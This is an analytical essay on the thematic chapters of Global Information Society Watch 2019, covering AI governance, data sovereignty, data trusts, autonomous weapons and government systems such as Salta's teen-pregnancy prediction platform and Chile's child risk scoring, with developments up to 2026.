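# The thematic chapters of Global Information Society Watch 2019 on AI, human rights and the Global South

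## The 2019 edition and the argument of its introduction

Global Information Society Watch (GISWatch) is an annual civil society report on digital technology, human rights and development. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of civil society organisations founded in 1990, publishes it. Each edition has one theme, and APC's *Global Information Society Watch 2019* (2019) is about artificial intelligence (AI), mainly as people in the Global South encounter it. ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, helped produce the edition, and the Swedish development agency, Sida, supported it.

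APC and ARTICLE 19 launched the edition in Berlin on 28 November 2019, at the Internet Governance Forum, the yearly United Nations meeting where governments, companies and civil society discuss internet policy. APC (2019) reported that more than 20 of the authors attended, and also recorded some impatience with the fashion for AI. Alex Comninos, who co-wrote one of the chapters, accepted that some uses of AI need their own rules but wanted campaigners to look first at existing national and international law.

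The book opens with a preface, an introduction and eight thematic chapters, which the edition calls thematic reports. The introduction and thematic chapters provide a framework for the 40 country reports and three regional reports that follow. Australia and India have two reports each, so the country reports cover 38 countries. In GISWatch's *Preface* (2019), Valeria Betancourt of APC and Mallory Knodel of ARTICLE 19 explain that they wanted such a book because people in the Global North have led the conversation about AI, while the systems operate in places with quite different values, incentives and economies.

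| Text | Authors and affiliation | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Vidushi Marda, ARTICLE 19 | Conceptual argument with published examples |
| Towards data governance that empowers the public | Philip Dawson and Grace Abuhamad, Element AI | Review of legal and policy proposals |
| Defending food sovereignty in the digital era | GRAIN | Company examples and secondary sources |
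| AI policing of people, streets and speech | Luis Fernando García Muñoz, R3D: Red en Defensa de los Derechos Digitales | Press, NGO and UN reports |
| Decolonising AI | Paz Peña, independent consultant; Joana Varon, Coding Rights | Case reports from Argentina and Chile; feminist and decolonial theory |
| Automating informality | Noopur Raval, University of California Irvine | Own field research in India; other studies |
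| Radicalising the AI governance agenda | Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami, IT for Change | Political economy argument from policy documents |
| The weaponisation of AI | Rasha Abdul Rahim, Amnesty International | Legal and human rights argument |
| Artificial intelligence for sustainable human development | Alex Comninos, Research ICT Africa; Emily Shobana Muller, Imperial College London; Grace Mutung'u, Strathmore University | Literature review; digital ID cases from India and Kenya |

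Of these authors, only Raval relies mainly on field research. The others work from law, policy papers, journalism and other people's studies. Most of them write for advocacy organisations, while Dawson and Abuhamad worked for an AI company when they wrote about how to govern data.

### Four explanations for flawed systems

Vidushi Marda, a lawyer who was then a digital programme officer at ARTICLE 19, wrote GISWatch's *Introduction* (2019). She defines AI broadly, as the ability of computers to exhibit intelligent behaviour, but nearly everything she discusses is machine learning, in which an algorithm improves at a task as it gets more data. Her examples are AI systems from 2019 that score borrowers, flag online posts, help with diagnosis or advise the police. She gives four reasons why such systems are neither neutral nor infallible, though many people believe they are both.

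One explanation is unfair data. A system learns from records of a discriminatory world and treats them as "ground truth", the correct answers against which it measures its own. Marda's example is a recruiting tool at Amazon that learned what a successful candidate looked like from past hires, and so screened out women. Another explanation is that the people who build the systems have biases and train the systems accordingly. A third is opacity. Some algorithms are hard to inspect, and some rely on correlations that make no sense to people, so nobody can properly explain why the system fails.

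Her fourth explanation, which she calls cross-cutting, is global power relations. A few people build AI systems and impose them on others. Companies in the United States, and increasingly in China, design most of these systems. Countries in the Global South receive the finished product, often as a pilot project or with a promise of economic growth, and have had no say in the choice of problem, data or safeguards. Marda thinks that the debate about AI, like the technology itself, amplifies some voices at the expense of others.

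Power is harder to test as an explanation than bad data or biased builders. An auditor can look for gaps in a training set, or run a face recognition product on photographs of different groups and compare the error rates. Marda proposes no comparable test for a power relation, and it is hard to see how one would separate its effect from that of poor data. Power can explain why the other faults last, since the people who suffer from the errors have little influence over the people who could correct them. That is plausible, but the introduction asserts it more than it demonstrates it. Marda's notes give two examples of discriminatory results, the Amazon tool and an American Civil Liberties Union test in which face recognition software wrongly matched 26 California legislators to mugshots. Both examples are American, which is awkward for a text about the absence of Southern evidence, though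 it also somewhat supports her complaint.

Marda illustrates the argument with predictive policing, software that analyses past crime to recommend where police should send officers. She challenges the first impression that this is an efficient answer to a hard problem.

Somebody first decides that the allocation of officers is the problem to solve. The training data are records of crime as institutions defined it over decades, with the biases of the people who ran them. Police records reflect where officers looked as well as where offences took place. Somebody also selects the data set, usually from certain places and populations, and the available data are already uneven because people report and scrutinise some groups more than others. Finally, a police force acts on the output in an unequal society. A more accurate model would not change most of these decisions. People could have made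 each of them differently, which is what Marda means when she calls the design of AI "profoundly political".

The example is hypothetical. Marda names no city or product and gives no error rate, so the example shows how bias could enter a system at each stage, but not how much bias does enter. Other chapters discuss policing systems that are in use.

She adds that when a government relies on a system built by a private company, the company's assumptions start to settle questions about privacy or free expression that courts and legislatures would otherwise decide, and that no adequate mechanism holds the company to account.

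### Rights, social justice and development

By 2019 a crowd of bodies was offering frameworks for governing AI, among them the UN Human Rights Council, UNESCO, a European Union expert group and industry associations. Marda sorts what they propose into three strands, according to what each asks of a system. (The edition's sharper criticism of voluntary ethics principles comes later, from Gurumurthy and Chami.)

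Human rights come first, as a minimum requirement. International human rights law consists of treaties and standards that oblige states to respect and protect rights such as privacy, expression, assembly and non-discrimination. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is the main treaty for most of these rights. A state that has ratified it is still bound by it when a machine does the state's work, so the test for any system is whether its effect on people's rights is lawful. Marda names two ways to apply this test.

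An organisation carries out a human rights impact assessment before it deploys a system, to establish whose rights the system could affect, whether the law permits the interference, and what would prevent or repair the harm. The edition's report on Thailand contains something close to one. According to *Creating Inclusive Information Societies in the Age of AI* (Sassetti and Franco Machado, 2019), the report considers adding machine learning to Apprise, a tool that helps police, inspectors and NGOs to recognise victims of forced labour, and uses the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to think through the effects in advance.

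Marda's other instrument, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, is for companies, which are not parties to human rights treaties. The principles, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, restate states' duty to protect people from abuse by businesses, set out businesses' responsibility to respect rights, and call for remedies when abuse occurs. They do not bind companies. Marda asks industry to affirm its commitment to them, a modest request given what she has just written about companies and public power.

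Both instruments also rely on a state to enforce the result. At the Berlin launch, Daniel Mwesigwa, who wrote the Uganda report, warned against assuming such a state. He said that in much of the South "we are not operating under mature, democratic systems", and that nobody guarantees a human rights framework either. APC considered the remark vital to the whole edition. His point is a more practical objection to the rights strand than anything in the introduction.

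Marda's own reservation is philosophical and comes from the historian Samuel Moyn, who holds that human rights aim to secure enough for everyone and are for that reason essential but "not enough". Securing that minimum does not limit inequality above it. Marda therefore includes a strand she calls social justice, which covers whether a system is fair, inclusive, transparent and accountable. For example, a credit-scoring system that is lawful, equally accurate for every group and open to appeal could pass a rights assessment, yet still send all the profit and know-how to another continent and leave borrowers with no say in how they are scored.

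Much of what Marda puts under social justice is already in human rights treaties. Freedom from discrimination is a human right, and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers work, health and education. She writes that the institutions and mechanisms of human rights and social justice are more distinct than similar, but declines to discuss how the two relate. Her claim that rights are insufficient therefore rests on Moyn's authority and not on a case from AI. The claim seems strongest for the distribution of wealth and control, and weakest for bias, where a lawyer would invoke equality law.

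The remaining strand is development. In 2015 the UN General Assembly adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals for 2030, from ending poverty and hunger to climate action. The test of an AI system here is whether it helps to reach these goals or, more loosely, brings economic growth. Marda sees much anxiety behind this strand, since governments fear that they will "miss the AI bus", and she warns against assuming that AI for development is good in itself. Comninos, Muller and Mutung'u go through the goals one by one in their chapter. Marda's argument implies, although she does not say it, that if rights are a minimum, a system that violates them should fail however much growth it brings. Governments have not generally put rights first when discussing access to AI, as the UN meetings of 2026 showed.

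### Two provocations and a definition

Marda ends the introduction with what she calls two provocations for researchers. The first is that the Global South is not monolithic, and neither are the effects of AI. A finding from one country may not hold in another with different courts, infrastructure and customs, and a researcher who treats "the South" as a single context, roughly the opposite of the North, will miss most of what matters. The second is that Southern jurisdictions form no part of the evidence base for AI governance and are considered only in retrospect, if at all. She wants research to build up from local cases, in as much detail as researchers have given the North.

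She takes her definition of the Global South from the sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos. The term usually means the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, but Santos uses it as "a metaphor for the human suffering caused by capitalism and colonialism", and for resistance to that suffering, rather than as a geographical concept. In his sense, the Global South also exists inside Europe and North America, among undocumented immigrants, the unemployed, minorities and victims of sexism, homophobia or racism.

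This is useful because it explains why a book about the South includes reports on Canada, Germany, Italy and New Zealand. It also lets a critic connect an immigration algorithm in Ottawa with a welfare algorithm in Latin America while recognising that rich countries have poor people too, and it challenges any government's claim to speak for everyone within its borders.

Santos's definition makes claims about the Global South harder to check. It includes the cause of the harm, so the statement that capitalism harms the Global South is true by definition. It also doesn't specify which countries belong, which a claim about countries requires. China is the obvious problem, because it negotiates alongside developing countries at the UN, yet Marda names it as a growing centre of AI design. Her second provocation depends on the ordinary, geographical meaning of the term. "Jurisdictions from the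 global South" can only be places on a map, since undocumented immigrants in Germany are not a jurisdiction. A reader who accepts both provocations must therefore use "global South" in a different sense for each.

In December 2019, APC made a submission to the UN Special Rapporteur on racism, an independent expert who was preparing a report on new technologies and racial equality (APC, 2019). The 13-page document draws on the introduction and all eight thematic chapters, arranged under headings such as predictive policing, labour and poverty. It repeats Marda's three strands of governance and her account of flawed systems, but omits opacity as an explanation for the flaws. Marda wrote about jurisdictions in the Global South, but the submission attributes to her a point about "developing countries". It also omits Santos's definition of the Global South, probably because a UN expert needs to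 know which states are at issue. The submission presents field research, press reports and theory together without distinguishing how strong each is.

### Southern participation since 2019

Attendance, at least, has changed since Marda described it. On 6 and 7 July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The General Assembly had created the forum by consensus. *Dialogue as Governance* (Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew et al., EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports that more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states took part. Earlier efforts had run mostly through smaller groups such as the G7 and the OECD. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the Dialogue, which meets again in New York in May 2027. APC's global programme director, Raman Jit Singh Chima, spoke in the governmental segment, and APC published the speech as *APC's keynote address at the UN Global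 Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*.

Taking part in the Dialogue does not guarantee influence. It makes no binding rules, and Joris de Mooij points out in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that its broad membership gives it legitimacy but also makes agreement harder. In *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (2026), Emrys Schoemaker of the United Nations University argues that a procedural decision, the scope of a 2027 review of the UN's digital cooperation framework, may determine how much say Southern countries have, because standards reflect the assumptions of those who write them and everyone else pays to adapt. This is a forecast, but the reasoning is very close to Marda's.

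Southern governments also want something different from what her introduction suggests. EJIL: Talk! found that the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The recurring theme across the meeting was access to the technology. Japan's statement also omitted rights, while Uruguay's invoked them, so the division is not neatly between North and South. Southern civil society took a different position from the bloc. The *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), from two coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, asked the same meeting for a Southern-led approach to AI based on human rights. Which position represents the South depends on whether the term means states or, as Santos uses it, the people whom states and markets have failed.

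Marda's complaint about evidence is harder to judge than the one about attendance. The UN now has a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI, which first met in March 2026 and must publish yearly reports. Tony Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the panel's origins in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). The developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and to have more say in nominating experts, but the Global North opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep the technology industry at a distance, yet four of the 40 experts hold their main posts at large US technology companies. The panel's task is to synthesise existing research, so if few researchers have studied AI systems in Kampala or Salta, it will have little to report about them,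 however many of its experts come from the Global South.

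## Arguments from law and political economy: ethics principles, data ownership and weapons

Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami of IT for Change, a non-profit organisation in Bengaluru, argue in GISWatch's *Radicalising the AI governance agenda* (2019) that mainstream proposals for governing AI try to make systems treat people fairly, but ignore who owns the data and who profits from it. For them, more research on Southern cases would not be enough. They work from policy documents and economic theory, as do Philip Dawson and Grace Abuhamad in their chapter on data trusts. Rasha Abdul Rahim's chapter on autonomous weapons is mostly legal argument. All five writers want new rules or institutions, so readers can check how far their proposals have progressed.

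### Biased treatment and unequal ownership

Gurumurthy and Chami find three blind spots in the debate: collective autonomy, economic self-determination, and the power to inspect algorithms.

On collective autonomy, they start from a Harvard project that mapped more than 32 influential sets of AI principles. Governments, companies and campaigners turned out to share the same worries about privacy, fairness and discrimination. Gurumurthy and Chami class the usual remedies as corrections of misrecognition, meaning that a system treats people wrongly because of who they are. What the remedies leave alone is maldistribution, an unfair division of wealth and of the means to create it. (The pair of terms comes from the philosopher Nancy Fraser, whom they do not cite.)

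Suppose a delivery app offers women fewer jobs than men. An auditor could find the bias and the company could remove it, but the company would still own the record of every trip. It uses that record to predict where demand will rise and what customers will pay, and neither the couriers nor a local competitor could do the same. Gurumurthy and Chami use the term "intelligence capital" for the economic advantage a firm gains by processing data it controls. They think a few transnational companies have closed off the valuable data so that nobody else can build a competing system. In their view, a fair society would promote what the economist Amartya Sen calls "equality of autonomy", people's ability and means to choose the course of their lives.

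They exaggerate when they write that existing proposals focus "exclusively" on misrecognition. The OECD's AI principles, which are among the documents they criticise, recommend data trusts as a way to share data fairly, as Dawson and Abuhamad point out elsewhere in the same edition. But this is only a recommendation, and none of the criticised documents would force a company to give anything up.

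### Ethics without enforcement

ARTICLE 19 had criticised the same kind of principles on different grounds seven months earlier, in *Governance with teeth* (2019). It accepts that ethics initiatives have some use, since they let people from many countries discuss questions that the law does not yet cover, but objects that they rarely change what anyone does. Most lack precise wording, independent oversight, a duty to report, and a remedy for people harmed by a system.

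ARTICLE 19 bases its argument on a series of cases, mostly American. Google published its AI principles after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to improve drone targeting, but never disclosed how far it applied them. It later set up an ethics board and dissolved it within days, after an outcry over some of its members. Microsoft claimed that it had given up sales on the advice of its ethics committee, but did not disclose which ones. ARTICLE 19 also cites a study in which telling software engineers to consider their profession's code of ethics had no observed effect on their work.

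In one case from Myanmar, before the military escalated its attacks on the Rohingya in 2017, local activists found that Facebook was automatically removing posts that contained "kalar", a slur against the Rohingya. The filter also caught people who were discussing the slur and how to discourage it, while those who wanted to use it as an insult switched to another spelling. Facebook was trying to do the right thing but did not know enough about the language and the place, so a more sincere commitment to ethics would not have helped.

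Better evidence for ARTICLE 19's argument came in February 2025, when Google removed from its website its pledge not to pursue the kinds of weapons and surveillance technologies it had listed. Google, which could drop the pledge whenever it chose, said that companies and governments needed to work together on AI that "supports national security". Amnesty International (2025) called for binding legislation in response.

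ARTICLE 19 proposes adding human rights law, which identifies who holds a right and who has the duty to respect it. That law binds a state that buys an AI system, but not the company that sells it. Like Marda, ARTICLE 19 asks companies to affirm their commitment to the UN Guiding Principles. Unless national law made that commitment binding, a company could drop it as easily as Google dropped its pledge.

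Gurumurthy and Chami's criticism would apply even if somebody solved the enforcement problem, because a company could respect every person's rights to privacy and equal treatment and still own all the intelligence capital. They therefore include a rights-based text, the Toronto Declaration on equality in machine learning, among the proposals they find inadequate.

### Data sovereignty and its risks

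Governments in the South have responded to AI with plans for start-ups and retraining, which Gurumurthy and Chami consider naive. They argue that development is a competition between countries for the more valuable stages of production, and that a country cannot move up if foreign companies hold the data its people generate. They quote a 2018 report by the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, on the "widening gap" between a few big winners in global production and everyone else. UNCTAD says the gap appeared while digital platforms were reorganising production. The timing suggests a connection, but it does not show how much of the gap comes from control of data.

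Inspecting algorithms also takes bargaining power. Members of the European Parliament could call for an audit of Facebook's profiling in 2018 because Facebook cannot abandon the European Union market. Most Southern countries have neither this leverage nor the regulators to use it. They must either accept a platform's secret rules about what people see or lose a service that much of their public communication depends on.

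The UN's Declaration on the Right to Development gives states the right and the duty to make their own development policies. Gurumurthy and Chami argue that a state cannot exercise that right today without data sovereignty, by which they mean the right of a state or community to control data about its people or from its territory. With it, a government could order companies to put data of national importance into a public pool that local firms, cooperatives and public services could use. To enforce such an order against a company based abroad, the government would restrict data transfers across the border and require companies to keep copies in the country, which is known as data localisation.

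They want every country to have the right to scrutinise the algorithms that shape social life on its territory, including by making access to source code a condition of entering the market. They also propose fair licensing of essential patents, controls on foreign investment in start-ups, and limits on profiling. A binding global framework on data and AI would protect these national powers, and a treaty on transnational corporations would deal with companies that ignore them.

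The diagnosis casts doubt on the national remedies. If a small country cannot make Facebook explain its algorithm, it is unclear why it could make Facebook hand over its data. Gurumurthy and Chami would presumably answer that the global framework is meant to solve this problem, but that framework needs the consent of the states whose companies benefit now. Localisation also achieves little by itself. A foreign company can store data in Nairobi and keep everyone there from using it, so the economic benefit depends on requiring the company to share the data. Gurumurthy and Chami also say little about chips and electricity, which a country needs as well as data to build a competitive AI system.

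A more serious objection is that localisation can strengthen a repressive state. China's cybersecurity law led Apple in 2018 to move Chinese customers' iCloud accounts and the encryption keys to a state-owned partner in Guizhou. Chinese authorities that wanted an account no longer had to go through American courts. A public pool of data "of national importance" could be worse, since the government decides what is important and can search the pool for its opponents.

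Gurumurthy and Chami do not discuss this danger, but parts of their chapter suggest a reply. They assign sovereignty to communities as well as nation states. Their global framework would impose duties on states towards democracy at home, and would weigh the public interest against the rights of the people whom the data describe. One could add that data stored abroad are not safe either, because foreign companies and governments can exploit them. This reply rebuts the claim that free data flows protect citizens, but it does not show that citizens of an authoritarian state would be better off with localisation. That depends on whether controls on government are in place before the data are localised, and Gurumurthy and Chami do not say which should come first. At the Berlin launch, Daniel Mwesigwa warned that much of the South lacks mature democratic systems, and his warning applies more strongly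 to localisation than to any other proposal in the edition.

Gurumurthy and Chami described the US government as pressing for unrestricted data flows and resisting disclosure of source code in trade negotiations, but it has since changed its position at least once. In October 2023 it withdrew its support for rules on both at the World Trade Organization, saying that it needed room to regulate its own technology companies. The e-commerce text that negotiators settled in July 2024 contains neither rule. Similar rules remain in regional agreements, including the one between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020, and have returned in bilateral bargaining. In July 2025 Indonesia, under threat of American tariffs, promised to give companies certainty that they could transfer personal data to the United States. This is close to what Gurumurthy and Chami feared, except that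 the pressure now falls on one country at a time.

The corporate treaty has moved slowly. The Human Rights Council set up a working group to negotiate it in 2014, and in 2019 Gurumurthy and Chami complained that corporate influence was holding it back. Fandel (2026), in *Binding Treaty talks open, Checkmate on corporate power*, for the campaign group Friends of the Earth International, reported that the twelfth session of talks was under way in Geneva on 12 October 2026. The drafts would require states to make companies liable in national law, so even a finished treaty would do most for people whose own courts, or those of the company's home country, are willing to act.

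### Fiduciaries and data trusts

In GISWatch's *Towards data governance that empowers the public* (2019), Dawson and Abuhamad look for an alternative to state or company control of data. They argue that people cannot meaningfully consent to uses of their data that they cannot foresee. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a political consultancy obtained data from up to 87 million Facebook profiles, which an academic project had collected for another purpose. Companies can also infer sensitive facts that a person never disclosed. Dawson and Abuhamad therefore compare two ways to make somebody else responsible for the user's interests.

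A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, holds power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. The American legal scholar Jack Balkin and others have proposed making large platforms "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty to their users. The legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence object that a platform's directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, and cannot be loyal to both shareholders and users when a use of data is profitable for the company but bad for the user. They compare such a platform to a doctor who earns a commission on certain prescriptions.

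In response, Balkin proposes defining a limited duty in statute and offering companies immunities or financial incentives to accept it. Dawson and Abuhamad argue that this duty would require too little of companies. Balkin describes it as a rule against behaving like "con men" or creating unreasonable risks, but ordinary negligence law already requires companies to avoid harm. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen doubt that such an arrangement is fiduciary and prefer to use competition law.

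Dawson and Abuhamad also imply that a fiduciary duty would not have prevented the Cambridge Analytica scandal. This is not obvious, because a strict duty of confidentiality might have made Facebook liable for letting an outside app collect the profiles. The conflict of loyalties is the better argument against the proposal, since it would exist however carefully a legislature worded the duty.

A data trust avoids that conflict by giving the duty to someone outside the platform. In a trust, an old device of English law, a settlor places an asset, or rights in an asset, into the trust. A trustee manages it for the beneficiary, and a charter states the purpose and terms. In the "bottom-up" version that Delacroix and Lawrence favour, users are both settlors and beneficiaries, and the assets are their legal rights over their personal data.

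If 50,000 people with diabetes record their blood sugar in the same app, the company can ignore a single user who objects to how it uses the records. The 50,000 could therefore place their data rights in a trust whose charter allows medical research but forbids sales to insurers. The trustee agrees to let the company use the records on those terms. If the company sells the records to an insurer a year later, the trustee can exercise everyone's right to take their data elsewhere by moving the records to a rival app, and can withdraw permission for further use. The company would lose most of its business if the app had 60,000 users, but only half of one per cent if it had ten million, in which case it may not care.

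The example depends on laws that some countries lack. Dawson and Abuhamad acknowledge that it is unclear whether people can pool such rights, and whether property or contract law would be the basis. A right to move data also does not help against a model that the company has already trained. Professional trustees would have to emerge and be paid, and if the money came from the companies that license the data, the conflict of interest would return. Dawson and Abuhamad give no example from the Global South, but they think civil law countries might adapt the trust quite easily, because Quebec's civil code treats it as property that nobody owns and that is set aside for a purpose.

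People also used "data trust" to mean different things. For Delacroix and Lawrence, a trust gives users more bargaining power, but a Canadian government paper suggested that a trust could process de-identified data without users' consent. Governments were mostly interested in getting more data to AI developers.

In 2018 the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, announced three "data trust" pilots with UK government bodies, on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and municipal services. It concluded that none of them needed trust law, but kept the name. The pilots therefore provided lessons about sharing data between organisations, but did not test whether a trustee can stand up to a platform.

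Sidewalk Labs, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, proposed an "independent urban data trust" in 2018 for data from the smart district it planned on Toronto's waterfront. Critics said the plan was vague and ignored residents' advice. It also placed no fiduciary obligations on the trustee, and those obligations are what make a trust worth having. Sidewalk Labs gave up the data trust in October 2019, when Waterfront Toronto, the public agency in charge of the land, insisted on leading data governance itself. In May 2020 the company abandoned the whole project and blamed the economic uncertainty of the pandemic. Dawson and Abuhamad called data trusts "indisputably promising", and neither the British pilots nor the Toronto project refuted them, because neither tried the kind of trust they recommended.

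### Autonomous weapons

Rasha Abdul Rahim's chapter, "The weaponisation of AI", sets out Amnesty International's case for a ban on autonomous weapons. She defines these as weapons that can select and apply force against targets without meaningful human control. The definition excludes drones with a remote pilot. Merely pressing a button to attack a target that the machine has selected does not count as meaningful control.

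Abdul Rahim makes different legal arguments about war and policing. In war, an attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants and must not cause disproportionate harm to civilians. She argues that this takes common sense and an understanding of people's intentions, and she relies on a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, then the UN expert on unlawful killings, who thought that robots had neither. The police must meet a stricter test and may use lethal force only as a last resort against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, after trying to persuade or calm the person if they can. She believes that no algorithm is likely to do this.

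These are predictions about technology, and better machines could weaken them. Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that machines do not panic or take revenge. Abdul Rahim answers that algorithms reproduce human biases and that human emotion sometimes leads to mercy. Her answer shows that machines make mistakes too, but not whether they would make more than soldiers do.

Two of Abdul Rahim's arguments would hold even for an accurate weapon. She argues that letting a machine decide who dies violates human dignity. She also argues that victims would have no remedy, because a court cannot punish a machine and no programmer, commander or manufacturer could be held accountable for actions they could not foresee. A critic could reply that a commander who releases an unpredictable weapon is responsible for that decision. But a prosecutor would have to prove recklessness, which is hard when everyone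 involved followed procedure.

On privacy, she adds that a weapon that chooses human targets needs masses of personal data. Campaigners have since developed this point. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* warns that such weapons could make mass surveillance normal in peacetime and spread into policing and border control.

By August 2019, 29 states had called for a ban. Most were in the global South, which Abdul Rahim thought might reflect a well-founded fear of becoming the targets. She named Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Israel, France and Germany as the states blocking negotiations. She was also encouraged by the technology industry, including Google's promise after Project Maven, which Google has since withdrawn.

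The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which decides by consensus. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the 128 states parties again failed to agree to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. This was a looser test than the one used in 2019, when 29 states had called for a ban. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law was sufficient.

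The need for consensus weakened the final text. An early proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), which plainly favours a treaty, describes how the protocol became an "instrument" over the last night, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". By half past three in the morning, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and a reference to prohibitions had been removed, reportedly because Russia objected to both. A group of government experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding.

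Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. They could do so by majority, as supporters of the ban on anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. That treaty has changed the practice of many armies, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons would likewise bind only the states that signed it.

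## Case reports of government systems: predicting pregnancy, scoring children and policing

Rules on data ownership and autonomous weapons were mostly proposals in 2019, but governments were already using AI to decide whom to visit, watch or arrest. Two chapters discuss such systems. In GISWatch's *Decolonising AI* (2019), Paz Peña and Joana Varon base a theory on a case from Argentina and a shorter one from Chile. In GISWatch's *AI policing of people, streets and speech* (2019), Luis Fernando García Muñoz covers many police systems, each in less detail.

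### Predicting pregnancy in Salta

Salta is a rural, strongly Catholic province in northern Argentina, and almost half its population is poor. On 20 March 2018, its Ministry of Early Childhood and Microsoft presented the Plataforma Tecnológica de Intervención Social (Technological Platform for Social Intervention), which was supposed to predict which children would leave school and which girls would become pregnant. *Predictive puericulture in Argentina* (Hagerty, Aranda and Jemio, 2023) gives the fullest history. "Territorial agents" visited homes in low-income districts, interviewed residents and recorded GPS positions. According to WIRED's *The Case of the Creepy Algorithm That ‘Predicted’ Teen Pregnancy* (2022), the database covered 200,000 residents of the city of Salta, including 12,000 women and girls aged 10 to 19.

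The data on each girl included her age, ethnicity, country of origin, disabilities and neighbourhood, the size of her household, whether the bathroom had hot water, and whether she was or had been pregnant. The ministry collected no data for this purpose on boys or men, and apparently none on contraception, sex education or sexual violence. A model trained on these data could link pregnancy to a lack of hot water, but not to a lack of teaching about contraception or to sexual assault.

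On 11 April 2018 the governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, said on television that the technology could give the name and address, five or six years ahead, of a girl who was "86 per cent predestined to have a teenage pregnancy". Congress opened hearings that week on a bill to legalise abortion. Urtubey opposed the bill, and the programme showed him on a split screen beside people who supported it. One of the ministry's partners was Fundación CONIN, a child nutrition charity whose founder, the paediatrician Abel Albino, testified against the bill in July.

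Peña and Varon call the platform "the perfect excuse" for opponents of abortion. By this argument, a state that knows which poor girls will become pregnant can intervene early, so nobody needs a new abortion law. The people in charge did oppose abortion, but the chapter quotes none of them making this argument, and the ministry gathered much of the data in 2016 and 2017, before the hearings. There is better evidence that the platform became part of the abortion debate than that anyone built it for that purpose. The Senate rejected the bill in August 2018, and in December 2020 Congress legalised abortion up to the fourteenth week.

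The Applied Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (LIAA) at the University of Buenos Aires examined a description of the method that a Microsoft employee had posted online. Its analysis, *About the automatic prediction of teenage pregnancies* (2019, though Hagerty and colleagues date it to July 2018), found that the developer had inflated the results by testing the model on near-copies of its training data.

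Pregnancies were the rarer outcome in the data, so the developer used a technique called SMOTE to create synthetic records, each a slightly altered copy of a real one. This is common practice, but he did it before randomly dividing the records into a training set and a test set. Suppose one record describes a pregnant 16-year-old who lives with four other people in a certain neighbourhood, and SMOTE makes ten near-copies. Some will probably land in the training set and others in the test set, so the model can predict those test cases correctly without learning any patterns that apply to other girls. LIAA pointed out that a model given only first and last names could get an excellent score this way. The developers claimed that 98.2% of predictions were correct, but LIAA concluded that nobody could know the true figure.

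A developer could correct this error in an afternoon by dividing the records first and copying only those in the training set. The data had worse problems. Families hide some pregnancies and end others in secret, so the survey probably missed more pregnancies in some social groups than in others. The agents also recorded a girl's circumstances at the same time as they asked whether she was or had been pregnant, but predicting a pregnancy five years ahead requires data from five years before it. LIAA wrote that the system could, at best, determine whether a girl was already pregnant or had been.

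It is therefore unclear what Urtubey's 86% meant. It could be the model's score for one girl, which nobody had validated, or the share of correct predictions, which is not any girl's chance of becoming pregnant. LIAA analysed the published method, not the ministry's working system. In September 2018 the World Wide Web Foundation urged the ministry to publish a technical report and evidence of the platform's effects, but the ministry published neither.

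According to Peña and Varon, the platform spread to three other Argentine provinces and to La Guajira in Colombia. They later examined its use in Brazil in the Feminist Internet Research Network's *Not My AI* (2022). In September 2019, Brazil's Ministry of Citizenship and Microsoft agreed on a six-month trial, called Projeto Horus, which began in the city of Campina Grande. The agreement involved no payment and released Microsoft from responsibility for damage. When Peña and Varon asked for the results, the ministry replied in December 2020 that it had no information about the margin of error and was not using the technology. WIRED reported in 2022 that nobody had assessed the platform's effects on girls in Salta, and that it was unclear whether the province had ever suspended it.

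### Scoring children in Chile

Peña and Varon's other case is Chile's Alerta Infancia, later called Sistema Alerta Niñez (Childhood Alert System). It gives risk scores to individual children, not to communities as they write. Matías Valderrama explains the method in *AI and Inclusion*, a study for the Latin American digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales. Researchers from Auckland University of Technology and Chile's Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez used records of 3.9 million children under 16, roughly all those in the country. They had up to 280 variables for each child, from school results and family benefits to crimes within 300 metres of the home.

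No database records every case of abuse, so the researchers instead predicted whether a child would have recorded contact with the child protection service, SENAME, within two years. The model worked best for children who were later separated from their families, a category that also included teenagers in youth detention. Among 14- and 15-year-olds, the best version placed just over three quarters of those later separated in the top 5% of scores.

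This is much better evidence than anyone produced for Salta, because the researchers tested the model on a third of the children, whose records they had held out of the training data. They acknowledged that later information might have leaked into the model, since officials might have updated some records after the date from which it was supposed to predict. The result is also little help in judging how many alerts are false. If 1% of 500,000 teenagers were later separated, the top 5% would include about 3,900 of those 5,000 and more than 21,000 who were not separated.

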